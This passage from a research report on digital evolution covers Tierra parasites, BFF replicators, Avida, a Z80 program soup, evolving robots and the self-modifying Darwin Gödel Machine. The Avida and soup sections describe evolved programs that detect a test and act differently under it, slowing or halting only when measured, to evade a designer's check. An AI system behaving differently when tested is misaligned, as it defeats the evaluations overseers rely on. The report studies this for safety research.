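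Ecoffet and colleagues argue that it can be good for an agent to depart from its search incentive, which AI safety researchers usually regard as a failure. Reasoning evolved because it helped people survive, but it also lets them question their desires and pursue justice, love or art. A society that ruthlessly maximised reproduction would eliminate most of these as inefficient. Similarly, an agent that departs from a crude search incentive might come closer to the ideal objective than one that follows that incentive faithfully. A powerful agent firmly bound to a slightly wrong objective could do great damage.

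The argument shows that departure can be good but gives little reason to expect it, since the same gap produced both addiction and justice. The comparison also favours departure because humans judge the outcome by values that the departure helped to produce. A designer who has to live with evolved agents would judge them by values that their departure did not produce. Ecoffet and colleagues leave open whether such agents would have values like ours, and offer few confident recommendations.

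The evidence from animals is mixed. People bred friendly dogs from wolves, and foxes became tame within 30 generations of selective breeding. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc. In the successful cases, people chose which animals would breed, whereas the toads bred in the wild without that selection.

### When dispositions change

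Bloat can lengthen a program without changing what it does. Stevenson's long and short programs executed the same two instructions, so selection had changed only their form.

Selection for robustness mostly changes how a program is built, but it can also affect behaviour. Wilke and Adami report that digital organisms with a fixed length still became more robust at high mutation rates, typically by copying more slowly. They suggest this can involve losing highly optimised functions. A disposition that depends on code that mutations easily break could therefore disappear even while the criterion rewards it.

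Selection for evolvability favours varied offspring, so it favours a disposition only when that disposition makes offspring more varied. If wall followers have more varied descendants than robots with memorised routes, wall following can spread under novelty search without being rewarded directly. By contrast, behaviour that games a criterion is copied because it scores well on that criterion, whether or not it makes offspring more varied.

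Value pressure follows only if the disposition causes extra copies and those copies tend to inherit it. Harris counts a trait as heritable only if every successor that a program with the trait could produce also has it, but under the Price equation a trait spreads as long as selection adds more to its share than faulty transmission removes. Suppose half of a population has a habit that brings 10% more copies. Selection alone would raise the habit's share to 52.4%. If 2% of the copies made by programs with the habit lose it through mutation, the share still rises, to 51.3%. If 5% lose it, the share falls to 49.8%.

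An agent's offspring may not inherit what it learns during its lifetime. In another case from the digital evolution collection, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved networks that had to learn which foods were poisonous. They changed the poisonous foods at random in each generation, so a network could not inherit the answer. But food and poison always alternated, and the networks evolved to reverse their response after each reward or punishment. Their offspring inherited this rule, but would have had no use for knowledge of any particular food. POET, by contrast, copies each agent's trained weights, so a habit acquired in training can spread in the same way as one produced by mutation.

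## Programs that copy themselves

The programs in Tierra copy themselves, whereas in novelty search, minimal criterion coevolution and POET the designer's code makes every copy. Thomas Ray, an ecologist, started Tierra with one short program, whose descendants compete for memory and processor time. In the earlier notation, g is zero, and a program leaves only the copies that it makes or gets other programs to make.

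### How Tierra works

Tierra is a virtual computer, with processors and memory simulated in software. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) gives safety as one reason for not using a real computer. Machine code that evolved on real hardware could turn into viruses that are hard to eradicate because they keep changing. Tierra's programs cannot run anywhere else, and the real machine handles them only as data.

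Ordinary machine code is also too fragile to evolve, since almost any random change breaks a program. Ray therefore designed a language of only 32 instructions, in which programs find places in memory by matching patterns instead of using numbered addresses. Two of the instructions do nothing and serve as the marks 0 and 1. A jump followed by the marks 0001 leads to the nearest 1110, which is the same pattern with each 0 and 1 swapped.

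A run starts with a single program, the ancestor, in a memory that holds 60,000 instructions. The ancestor is 80 instructions long and does nothing except copy itself:

1. It finds the marks at its beginning and end and subtracts one address from the other to get its length.
2. It requests a free block of memory of that length.
3. It calls its copying routine, which copies the whole program into the new block, one instruction at a time.
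4. It executes a "divide" instruction, which gives the new program a processor of its own. It then goes back to step 2.

The first copy takes 839 executed instructions and each later one 813. After about 400,000 instructions, some 375 programs fill the memory to 80%.

Ray's operating system lets a program write only to its own block of memory and the one it is filling for its offspring, but the program can read and run other programs' code. A "slicer" gives each program a short turn on the processor in rotation. Once the memory is 80% full, a "reaper" removes the program at the head of a queue. New programs join at the back, and a program moves forward when it makes errors, so the reaper usually removes old programs first but removes faulty ones sooner than it otherwise would.

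Mutation comes from three sources. The system flips a random bit somewhere in memory about once per 10,000 instructions executed, and flips another about once per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Instructions also misfire occasionally, for example by adding two instead of one.

### What evolved

When the slicer gives every program turns of the same length, short programs have an advantage because they have less to copy. Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes a program of 22 instructions that copies itself in 146 processor cycles, compared with 839 for the ancestor. In other runs, programs shrank to 27 or 30 instructions and no further, however long the runs continued.

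A 36-instruction program from a much longer run evolved a technique that programmers call unrolling the loop. In every round, the ancestor's copying loop has to check whether it has finished and jump back to the start. The evolved loop copies three instructions per round instead of one, so it does this a third as often. This cut the time needed to copy one instruction from ten cycles to six, and a separate adaptation doubled the program's share of processor time.

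Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions of a run, and a single flipped bit can create one. In the ancestor, the pattern 1100 marks the start of the copying routine, and 1110 marks the end of the program. If a mutation changes 1100 to 1110, the program calculates its length as 45 instructions and copies only that much of itself. Its offspring has no copying routine, but when it calls one, the search can find the right pattern in a neighbour, and the offspring's processor then runs the neighbour's code.

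The host loses nothing directly, although it now has a smaller and faster competitor. As parasites spread, hosts become scarce, and most parasites end up too far from a copying routine. Their calls fail, the errors push them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recover. The parasites' advantage therefore shrinks as they become common. Behaviours in novelty search also lose their advantage as they become common, but that is because of a scoring rule, which is absent here.

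Some hosts evolved resistance to parasites. When Ray put a 45-instruction parasite between two resistant hosts, each 79 instructions long, the parasite reproduced a little and then died out. Hosts of this length dominated some runs for long periods, sometimes until 51-instruction parasites got past their defence. Ray tested 15 variants of the 51-instruction parasite against a resistant host, and only one could persist alongside it.

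Another defence was to take over the parasites' processors. The program that does this, the hyper-parasite, has 80 instructions, 19 of them different from the ancestor's. When a parasite runs the hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine never returns control. It loads the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's location and length, and from then on that processor copies the hyper-parasite. Hyper-parasites drove the ordinary parasites to extinction.

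### Why Ray refused a fitness function

Ray claims that artificial selection can never be as creative as natural selection because the programmer must decide beforehand what to reward. A candidate that cannot copy itself needs outside code to do it, and that code needs a rule for choosing what to copy. Candidates therefore cannot evolve a way of succeeding that the rule does not reward. When programs copy themselves, anything that leads to more copies counts as success. In Tierra, only efficient copying mattered at first. Resistance also mattered once parasites appeared, though Ray had written no rule that rewarded either parasitism or resistance.

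The argument is too strong, because what a candidate must do to satisfy a fixed rule can change. In minimal criterion coevolution, for instance, a maze's success depends on which solvers exist at the time. Self-copying also does not by itself create new ways to succeed. Taylor points out that Tierra's programs could exploit each other only because the language let them search for, read and run a neighbour's code.

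Ray deliberately gave up what this report calls the anchor, and he also acknowledged the drawback. He quotes Cariani, a theorist of emergence, who wrote that systems that evolve their own standards of success "would not be useful for accomplishing our purposes", because their standards might diverge from ours.

### Replicators from random code

Ray wrote the ancestor by hand, so Tierra cannot show whether self-copying would arise without a designer. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) started from random bytes instead of an ancestor and used no fitness function.

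The main system holds 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each. Its language, BFF, treats ten of the 256 possible byte values as instructions. These move two pointers, increase or decrease a byte by one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, or control loops. In each round, or epoch, the system picks random pairs of programs, joins each pair into one 128-byte program, runs it for a limited number of steps, and splits it again. The system never adds or removes programs, so a program can copy itself only by overwriting its partner.

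Such a program can spread quickly. If every program meets one partner per epoch, and a replicator always overwrites its partner when it comes first in the pair, its numbers initially grow by half each epoch. From a single copy, it would hold half the memory after about 30 epochs. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected takeovers from the resulting repetition, which makes the memory's contents much easier to compress. They ran four versions of the experiment 1,000 times each:

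| Starting programs | Random mutation | Epochs | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| All random | Yes | 16,000 | About 40% |
| All random | No | 16,000 | About 50% |
| All random | Yes | 128 | 3 of 1,000 |
| Random, plus one hand-written replicator | Yes | 128 | 22% |

The short runs suggest that the starting bytes rarely contain a replicator that later takes over. The last row shows that even a working replicator usually fails, because another program can overwrite it before it spreads.

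Replicators also arose in other languages. In a version of Forth where a single byte can copy itself, they took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. With the instruction set of the Z80, a real microprocessor, several kinds of replicator first formed what Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call a sort of symbiotic ecosystem, and more robust ones then replaced them. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, no replicator appeared in billions of executions. The shortest one the team could write by hand takes 60 bytes, and a modified version of the language still needs 25. Replicators spread readily in both versions once the team had inserted one, so both lacked a first replicator short enough to arise by accident.

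Because takeovers occurred without mutation, the team concluded that replicators arise mostly from programs rewriting themselves and each other. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, a follow-up from an overlapping group at Google, revises this. They built a test that recognises a single replicator before it has spread, and found that interacting programs produce the first one after about 5 million programs tested. They then removed all interaction and generated bytes at random. The table gives the number of programs tested per replicator found:

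| How random bytes are drawn | Whole programs replaced | 1% of bytes changed at a time |
|---|---|---|
| All 256 values equally likely | 29 million | 440 million |
| In the proportions that interacting programs write | 1.7 million | 19 million |
| Half instructions, half other values | 450,000 | 4.1 million |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 | 990,000 |

The value 64 helps by making it easier for the two pointers to start at matching places in the two programs. Knierim and colleagues correctly conclude that interaction is not an unusually powerful way to find replicators, but the result depends on the mix of bytes. When bytes change about as slowly as they do in BFF itself, chance beats interaction only with the two mixes that people designed to suit replicators.

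Selection requires interaction, because a replicator that never interacts with another program has nowhere to put a copy. When Knierim and colleagues restricted the copying that joins pieces of code from different sources, replicators still appeared but did not take over.

### Degrees of self-copying

Self-reproduction is a matter of degree, so it is misleading to sort systems into those that copy themselves and those that do not. *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (Taylor, 2019) divides evolution into three processes: generating behaviour from a genetic description, evaluating that behaviour, and reproducing with variation. Evaluation includes anything that affects how long an individual lives and how many offspring it has. Each process, not just selection, can be extrinsic or intrinsic, which matters because an intrinsic process can itself evolve. According to *The Importance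 of Open-Endedness (for the Sake of Open-Endedness)* (Taylor, 2020), the label "self-reproducing" fits a system better when more of these processes are intrinsic.

Taylor's 2019 paper classes Tierra's evaluation as intrinsic and its generation of behaviour as extrinsic and trivial, because a fixed virtual processor simply executes the code. In most versions of novelty search, two or all three processes are extrinsic. Applying the same questions to BFF gives this comparison:

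| Process | Novelty search | Tierra | BFF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating behaviour | Designer's simulator | Designer's virtual processor | Designer's interpreter |
| Evaluation | Designer's novelty score | Competition between programs, under the slicer and reaper | Programs overwriting each other |
| Reproduction | Designer's code | Program copies its instructions; the system supplies a processor and most mutations | Program copies its bytes; the system may add mutations |

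Even the last row is mixed for Tierra. The system automatically creates a small working memory for each new program's processor, but some variation became intrinsic during the runs. Parasites copied code inaccurately and moved pieces of it between programs, so evolution continued even when Ray switched mutation off.

Other systems, such as Avida, combine self-copying with a designer's test. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) describes such a system, which never copies programs itself but lets those that solve preset tasks interact more often.

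In Messenger, a University of Delaware magazine, Ray says that he predefined nothing else except the "physics and chemistry" of the programs' world. This exception covers a great deal, because it includes the slicer, which sets the length of each program's turn. With turns of equal length, the 22-instruction program copies itself 5.75 times as fast as the ancestor. If turns are proportional to a program's length, it copies itself only about 1.6 times as fast. If they are proportional to the square of the length, the ancestor copies itself about 2.3 times as fast as the short program. Ray could therefore reverse the direction of selection on length without scoring any programs. He used the last setting to select for large programs, and one such run produced programs of more than 23,000 instructions.

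However, the setting gave him no control over how programs became short. A program could become shorter by having a tighter copying loop, or by leaving out the copying routine and using a neighbour's. Similarly, the rule against writing in another program's memory prevented programs from overwriting their neighbours, which is how every BFF replicator spreads, but not from running their neighbours' code or capturing their processors.

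### What self-copying rewards

These habits are part of each program's code, so its copies inherit them. In most cases the code also shows how a habit leads to more copies. This is a simple form of value pressure. No program in Tierra or BFF learns or represents a goal, so the habits are only fixed ways of acting.

Fast copying is the most direct example. Ray switched off mutation and put pairs of programs in competition. Programs of 79 and 80 instructions coexisted, but one of 89 instructions, which executed about 40% more instructions than normal to copy itself, died out in under a million instructions. The programs also differed in other ways, so this is not a perfect test of copying speed. The ability to capture resources also spread, in the program that doubled its share of processor time. Parasites and hyper-parasites spread by exploiting their neighbours.

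Exploitation did not always reduce variety. Ray started one community with hosts of 20 lengths, and only the eight shortest remained after 30 million instructions. When he added a parasite to the same community, 16 lengths remained, including the parasite's.

Cooperation spread after hyper-parasites had eliminated the parasites, when most neighbours were close relatives. Programs of 61 instructions then took over that could copy themselves only next to similar programs. Each one jumps to a pattern at the end of its neighbour, and execution continues from there into the program's own beginning. Ray suggests that the arrangement spread because it allowed shorter code, since these programs are 24% shorter than the ancestor. Cheaters of 27 instructions exploited this arrangement by settling between the cooperating programs and capturing the processor as it passed from one to the other.

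Ray also split the ancestor's functions by hand between two programs, neither of which could reproduce alone. Together they formed a stable partnership. He did not know whether such partnerships had ever evolved in Tierra without help.

### Why these worlds stayed simple

According to Taylor, every run of Tierra eventually reached a state in which the only new variants were neither better nor worse than the old ones. Taylor credits this stagnation, in Tierra and similar systems, with starting research on open-endedness as a field. Before Tierra, Conrad and Pattee, who built an artificial ecosystem in 1970, had warned that variation and natural selection might not be enough to keep producing new things, even within an ecosystem.

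Taylor does not rule out that larger populations and longer runs could help, but several causes lie in Tierra's design. Its programs build their offspring out of nothing, so they never have to take material from one another, and no food chains can form. The language allows programs to interact in only a few ways. Programs also cannot evolve a new kind of processor or a new way of turning their code into behaviour.

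The 2024 experiments do not yet resolve this objection. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that complexity may keep increasing after a replicator takes over, but they describe their evidence as anecdotal, and the later replicators they report are mainly better than earlier ones at copying themselves.

Parasites appeared long before the runs stalled, so the stagnation does not count against the evidence for value pressure, but it undermines Ray's hope that freeing programs from a fitness function would be enough for open-ended evolution. Taylor argues that reproduction, variation and selection can at best keep a population exploring a fixed space of possibilities, and that enlarging this space depends on what organisms are made of and what their world contains. One of his suggestions for software is to let programs find and use new resources on the internet, which would weaken the isolation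 that Ray built in for safety.

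## Adding a designer's test to self-copying programs

Tierra's programs became better at copying themselves and at exploiting their neighbours, and neither skill is much use outside Tierra. A designer who wants useful work from self-copying programs can reward that work with something that helps them copy, such as processor time. The designer's test and the competition to copy then both act on the same population, and they may favour different programs.

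### Processor time as a reward

In 1992 Chris Adami tried to get Tierra's programs to solve mathematical problems without prescribing a method. Ofria and Wilke write in *Avida* that his system gave a program extra processor cycles if, for instance, it read two numbers and output their sum. The bonus had to exceed the number of cycles the calculation used. If addition takes 20 cycles and the bonus is 50, the program has 30 extra cycles for copying. If the bonus is only 10, the program falls behind neighbours that never add.

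Tierra proved too limited for this work, and in 1993 Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown joined Adami to build Avida. Its world has a fixed number of cells, each with room for one program. Programs copy themselves and divide much as in Tierra, but the system puts each offspring into a nearby cell, killing any program already there. By default, programs cannot read or write each other's code, so parasites like Tierra's cannot arise. Each program has a "merit" that sets its speed, so a program with twice the merit executes twice as many instructions in the same time.

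In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues used Avida to study how complex abilities evolve. They rewarded programs for performing any of nine logic functions on 32-bit strings. The two simplest functions each doubled a program's merit. The hardest, EQU, which marks the positions where two strings agree, multiplied it by 32. A program that performed all nine would run about 34 million times as fast as one of the same length that performed none.

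A program's expected rate of reproduction is then

**fitness = replication efficiency × merit**

where replication efficiency is the program's length divided by the number of instructions it executes per offspring. Because the two factors multiply, a program that cannot copy itself has a fitness of zero, however many functions it performs. But a large reward can pay for much worse copying. In one run, the mutation that produced EQU also destroyed the function AND, which had multiplied merit by 4. Merit still rose eightfold, so the mutant would have had an advantage even if it had needed seven times as many instructions to copy itself.

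Lenski and colleagues started 50 populations with a hand-written ancestor that could copy itself but performed no logic functions. After about 16,000 of the ancestor's generations, 23 populations had evolved the logic function EQU. Of the 23 mutations that completed it, 13 made copying less efficient. Twenty would have been harmful overall if EQU had not been rewarded, so the designer's reward had clearly changed which mutations could spread.

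In another 50 populations, Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU. None evolved it, even though these populations produced more variants because their programs tended to be shorter and to reproduce faster. A reward cannot favour an ability that no program has yet, and without rewards for simpler functions, selection did not preserve the parts from which EQU could evolve. No particular part was essential, though. When the researchers withheld the reward for just one or two of the simpler functions, 34% of populations still evolved EQU.

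### Deleting the faster mutants

Lehman and colleagues describe another Avida study, in which Ofria wanted to hold copying speed constant to study robustness to mutation separately. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Copying rates stayed level at first but later began to rise.

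This happened because the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. Some programs had evolved to stop copying when they received those numbers. In the population, where the inputs varied, they performed rewarded tasks and copied quickly. This could evolve without any program anticipating the test, because the system deleted every mutant that copied quickly during the test, and the only fast mutants left were ones that behaved differently there.

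Ofria then drew the test's inputs from the same random distribution that programs received in the population. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Programs now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. A program that performed them half the time had an even chance of looking slow when tested.

The system tested only new mutants, so a mutant faced an even chance of deletion only once, and exact copies of a mutant that passed were not tested. If a task doubles copying speed, a program that performs it half the time copies 1.5 times as fast on average. After five generations, this advantage has grown to a factor of 7.6, which easily makes up for losing half of the original mutants.

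The rule that finally worked used no separate test. Ofria tracked copying rates along each line of descent and, during the run itself, deleted any program that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This comes close to measuring realised fitness. A program could no longer benefit from behaving differently under test, because the rule was applied to its behaviour in the population.

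Test environments can also give misleading results when programs have not evolved to respond to them. Ofria and Wilke point out that Avida's test runs one program at a time, so it leaves out interactions between programs. It also does not properly reproduce the population's limited resources.

### Random programs with polynomials to solve

Avida's programs descend from a hand-written ancestor. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala and colleagues at Google (2026) instead start with random bytes, like the 2024 experiments, which had no tasks, but they add a test. Their system holds 524,288 programs of 32 bytes each, written in the machine code of the Z80 microprocessor. It divides them among 32 niches. Each niche is a grid of 128 by 128 programs and has its own polynomial for them to calculate, such as 2n, n² + n or n³.

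Each epoch has five steps:

1. The system gives every program a 1 in 64 chance of mutation, which replaces one of its bytes at random.
2. It pairs programs up. A program's partner is usually a neighbour, but 5% of the time the system draws it from the whole population.
3. It runs the first program of each pair alone on three random inputs between 0 and 15, and checks the answers. Cicala and colleagues call this step validation.
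4. If all three answers are right, the pair interacts with a probability of up to 1. Otherwise the probability is 0.3.
5. Programs interact as in the 2024 experiments. The joined pair runs for up to 512 instructions, starting with the first program.

A correct answer only gives a program more chances to run beside a partner, and a solver that cannot copy itself gains nothing from them. Solving also does not protect a program from its neighbours. The system tests only the first program of a pair, so a replicator in the first position can overwrite a solver in the second.

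The reward is also much weaker than Avida's. A solver interacts at most 3.3 times as often as a program that fails, whereas performing EQU alone made an Avida program run 32 times as fast.

### Bulky and compact replicators

The first replicators to take over were long chains of instruction pairs, each of which copied two bytes into the partner. The chain filled all 32 bytes and left no room for a calculation. As these replicators spread, they overwrote programs that could solve tasks, and the number of solved tasks fell.

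Compact replicators then replaced them. These use LDIR, a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. The version that Cicala and colleagues used in their robustness tests needs only four bytes, which leaves 28 for other purposes. As compact replicators spread, the number of solved tasks rose back to its earlier level and then passed it.

To test whether the tasks caused this change, Cicala and colleagues compared 100 runs with tasks and 100 without. Compact replicators took over in both. They took over more slowly without tasks, even though those runs let every pair interact and so gave programs more opportunities to copy themselves in each epoch.

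Compact replicators won even without a reward because they were more robust to mutation. A mutation changes one of 32 bytes. It has a 1 in 8 chance of hitting the four bytes that a compact replicator needs for copying, but it always hits the copying code of a bulky one. In direct tests with one, four and eight rounds of mutation and copying, compact replicators kept working significantly more often than bulky ones.

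The tasks had a larger effect when the researchers disabled LDIR and two related instructions. Programs then evolved loops around LDD, which copies one byte at a time. The tested example takes 11 bytes. These loops consistently replaced the bulky replicators when the programs had tasks, but the change was still incomplete after ten million epochs without them. Although the test checked only arithmetic, it strongly affected how programs copied themselves, because a shorter copying routine left room for the arithmetic.

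In both versions, however, robustness and the reward favoured the same replicators. These comparisons show that a designer's test can speed up a change that self-copying already favours, but not that the test could have reversed one.

Cicala and colleagues also set a low threshold for success, counting a niche as solved when at least 10% of its programs give the right answer for all 16 inputs. Most programs in a solved niche might therefore be copying themselves without performing the designer's task.

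### How badly a solver can copy

The cost of poor copying is easy to estimate. A program that passes the test interacts with probability

**p = 1 − C × k / 512**

where k is the average number of instructions it executes during the test and C is a penalty coefficient, normally 0.3. The penalty favours cheap calculations. A solver that uses half the instruction budget has a probability of 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85.

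Consider a solver and a non-solver that meet repeatedly, with an equal chance of coming first. Let r be the probability that a program overwrites its partner with a working copy once they interact. The solver gains a place with probability 0.85 × r(solver) when it comes first, and loses one with probability 0.3 × r(non-solver) when the other does. The two balance when

**r(solver) / r(non-solver) = 0.3 / 0.85 ≈ 0.35**

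The solver can therefore spread as long as its copying success rate is more than about 35% of the non-solver's. For example, if the non-solver copies itself in 90% of interactions, the solver needs to do so in more than about 32%.

| Instructions used in the test | Penalty coefficient | Solver's chance of interacting | Break-even reliability relative to a non-solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.3 | 0.99 | 30% |
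| 92 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 32% |
| 256 | 0.3 | 0.85 | 35% |
| 512 | 0.3 | 0.70 | 43% |
| 512 | 0.7 | 0.30 | 100% |

The first two rows use the least and most compute-intensive of the self-copying solvers that Cicala and colleagues list, both of which needed far less than half the budget. The last row uses the highest penalty the team tried, at which a solver that uses its whole budget gains nothing from solving.

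This simplified calculation assumes that a failed copy leaves both programs intact, although in the real system it could damage either of them. It also assumes that every copy of a solver can still solve the task. If a tenth of the copies lose that ability, the break-even reliability in the 0.85 case rises from 35% to 39%.

The same arithmetic helps explain why the number of solved tasks fell early on. The table below lists four invented programs and, for each, the chance of interacting multiplied by the chance that an interaction produces a working copy.

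| Program | Chance of interacting | Chance of a working copy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task, cannot copy itself | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies itself well, does not solve | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Solves, copies itself 30% of the time | 0.85 | 0.3 | 0.255 |
| Solves, copies itself 40% of the time | 0.85 | 0.4 | 0.34 |

The first program cannot copy itself, so its copying rate stays at zero however large the bonus. If a solver can copy itself, the size of the bonus matters. A small improvement in copying between the third and fourth programs determines whether solving the task spreads or disappears.

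### Telling the test from the real thing

As the designers raised the penalty on running time, programs executed fewer instructions during the test, as intended, mostly because they evolved to halt once they had the answer.

In a minority of runs, programs behaved differently in the test and in interactions. The system holds the test input in a processor register called D, and this input is non-zero 15 times out of 16. During an interaction, the system always sets the register to zero. Some programs evolved to halt only if the register was not zero, so they usually stopped early when tested but kept running during interactions. This behaviour became more common as the penalty rose, although the correlation was weak.

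Some lineages also skipped the copying step during the test. A copy made then is useless because the system discards the blank half of memory where the program writes it. Skipping the step saves 32 to 46 instructions, which raises the chance of interacting by only two or three percentage points with the usual penalty coefficient.

As in Ofria's experiment, the test differed from normal life in a way that programs could detect, and selection favoured those that responded to the difference. The consequences were milder because Cicala and colleagues wanted correct answers using few resources, and a program that skips copying during the test still has to give correct answers. But anyone who used the same test run to check whether these programs copy themselves would wrongly conclude that they do not.

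### What self-copying costs the designer

Self-copying is a handicap if the aim is only to solve polynomials. Cicala and colleagues ran a version in which the system itself overwrites the second program with an exact copy of the first, while the niches, test and rewards stay the same. They ran each version 2,000 times.

| Type of polynomial | Number of tasks | Runs that solved a task, self-copying | Runs that solved a task, copying by the system |
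|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 18 | Large majority | Large majority |
| Quadratic | 10 | About 50–60% | More than 96% on average |
| Cubic | 4 | 3.8–7.0% | 21.0–30.8% |

Programs in the second version have all 32 bytes free for arithmetic and never pass on a faulty copy. A program that computes n + 1 needs only three bytes there, while a self-copying solver uses nine. In the earlier notation, h is zero, and the code that meets the designer's criterion no longer has to share space with a copying routine.

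Self-copying populations reached the same task by more varied routes. The researchers recorded which solved niche had most recently contributed material to each lineage. When the system did the copying, a task's solution usually came from the same niche in most runs, whereas self-copying populations drew on several. This held at every mutation rate they tried, so extra mutation alone does not explain it. However, the researchers recorded only where a lineage had been, and the useful code may have come from somewhere else. The more varied routes did not lead to more solved tasks.

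Self-copying and problem-solving sometimes became closely linked. One program that evolved to calculate n³ first copies itself into the other half of memory, then jumps between the original and the copy as it calculates. A mutation that stopped the copying would probably break the calculation too, so the designer's test indirectly helps preserve the program's ability to copy itself.

The arrangement of the tasks also had a large effect. When Cicala and colleagues isolated the niches completely, programs solved only linear polynomials. The best results came when 5% of pairings drew on the whole population, since solutions to easy tasks could then reach niches with harder ones. Very frequent mixing was harmful. Giving the entire population one task at a time did not help either. Programs then solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, even with partial credit for nearly correct answers. As with EQU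 in Avida, rewarding a hard task achieved little unless programs could also benefit from the easier steps towards it.

### Robots that must survive and work

Robots that evolve while in use face a similar combination of pressures, because they have to keep running and meet each other as well as do their job. Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben (2014), in *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, tested a system called MONEE on 100 simulated wheeled robots. A small neural network drives each robot, and the robot's genome lists the network's weights.

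After about 2,000 time steps of activity, a robot stops and becomes an "egg" for 200 steps. Active robots that come within about nine body lengths transmit their genomes to it. The egg then selects one genome, mutates it and becomes an active robot again.

In the control version, called mEDEA, the egg selects at random. Robots that travel further reach more eggs and so leave more offspring, though nobody scores them for distance. MONEE adds the task of collecting pucks scattered around the arena. Each genome arrives with the number of pucks its robot has collected, and the egg favours genomes with high counts.

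In MONEE, fixed software transmits, selects and mutates the robots' genomes, whereas Avida's programs copy themselves. But a robot's behaviour determines how many eggs it reaches, so MONEE's robots can gain more copies in a way that is not scored, which is not possible in POET.

Over 64 runs, the robots in MONEE learned to collect far more pucks than the control robots, and they spread their genomes to eggs about as often. Haasdijk and colleagues chose an easy case, however, because driving around helps a robot both to find pucks and to meet eggs. In other settings, a robot can spread its genome without doing its task well. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (2017), a review of the field, notes that robots can evolve mating strategies, such as seeking out as many encounters as possible. For a similar reason, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Energy as a Common Currency for Understanding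 Embodied Evolution*, want studies to report both task scores and how long robots keep running on an energy budget.

In *Combining Conflicting Environmental and Task Requirements in Evolutionary Robotics*, Haasdijk (2015) set the two pressures against each other by making the pucks poisonous. Each puck shortened the robot's remaining life by a fixed percentage, which ranged from zero to 50% across experiments. At 50%, a robot that collects three pucks in quick succession keeps only an eighth of its remaining life.

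Robots evolved to avoid poisonous pucks when the eggs' selection was random, but kept collecting them when it favoured high puck counts. In the latter case, their collection rate while active was almost the same with a 20% penalty as with harmless pucks. It dropped noticeably at 50%, but they still collected many more pucks than the control robots.

Haasdijk found this surprising, because a robot with a shorter life reaches fewer eggs. Suppose, for example, that a robot that avoids pucks reaches ten eggs, and a robot that collects them reaches six of the same ten. If each egg selects at random from the genomes it has received, the avoider gets seven offspring on average and the collector gets three. If each egg selects the genome with more pucks, the collector gets six and the avoider gets four. The designer's rule determines which genome is selected at every egg both robots reach, so it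 can outweigh the effect of a considerably shorter life.

Haasdijk also measured how strongly behaviour correlated with the number of offspring. With the task, the correlation for pucks was clearly higher than that for distance in the control runs at penalties up to 20%, but only slightly higher at 50%. The comparison is rough because it involves different behaviours in different experiments, and a correlation does not prove that the behaviour affected the number of offspring.

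Designers can adjust the strength of their rule. Fernández Pérez, Boumaza and Charpillet (2014), in *Comparison of Selection Methods in On-line Distributed Evolutionary Robotics*, added four selection methods to the mEDEA system. Weak selection was enough for robots to perform well quickly, and stronger selection improved performance further, especially in foraging.

A strong rule can still miss part of what the designer wants. Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben wanted their robots to collect both red and green pucks. They then changed the environment so that robots slowed down if they mixed colours, dropping to half speed if they collected equal numbers of each. When eggs only added up the pucks, most populations came to collect almost only one colour. The researchers largely corrected this by giving more credit for whichever colour was scarcer among the genomes in an egg, but the correction failed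 when they made the speed penalty severe.

### When a bonus steers replicators

A bonus keeps a wanted behaviour in the population when it brings a program more copies than the behaviour loses. The designer therefore needs to know how many copies the behaviour loses, and this number can change as copying evolves. In the soup, bulky replicators could not add a calculation without destroying their copying code, while compact replicators needed only a few spare bytes and some running time for the same calculation.

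The timing of the bonus also matters. In Avida, a program that performs a task does not speed up until it divides, when the system updates its merit and gives the new merit to both parent and offspring. Ofria and Wilke explain that an immediate reward could favour mutants that perform tasks but never divide. Such mutants could take up all the processor time and effectively stop reproduction in the population. Updating merit only at division prevents this, because a program must reproduce to benefit.

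Replicators have more to gain from evading a prohibition than from evading a reward. Avida rewarded programs for showing that they could calculate EQU, so hiding that ability would not have helped them. Ofria's rule punished fast copying, which produces more copies whenever the rule fails to catch it. Any inherited difference between behaviour under test and behaviour in the population could then spread. The evidence for this contrast comes from only a few systems, but it follows directly from what selection acts on, because the test affects a program's future only through the copies it leaves.

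Even a well-designed bonus rewards only what it measures. The soup's test checks whether a program can evaluate a polynomial on three inputs, but does not limit how aggressively the program overwrites its neighbours afterwards.

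## Self-modifying agents judged by benchmarks and language models

In all the systems described so far, mutation changes a number or an instruction at random, and selection determines which variants are kept. A language model can instead read a program, work out why it failed and write a specific change. Since 2023, researchers have used language models in open-ended search to write new variants and to judge which new tasks are worth pursuing.

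### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Because such proofs are infeasible for real AI systems, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the proof with a test in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) evolves coding agents. Each agent combines a fixed language model with Python code that sets the model's prompts, tools and order of work. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Since an agent's job is to edit code, it can also edit its own Python code.

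Each iteration has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far.
2. A separate language model reads the log of a benchmark task that the parent failed. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
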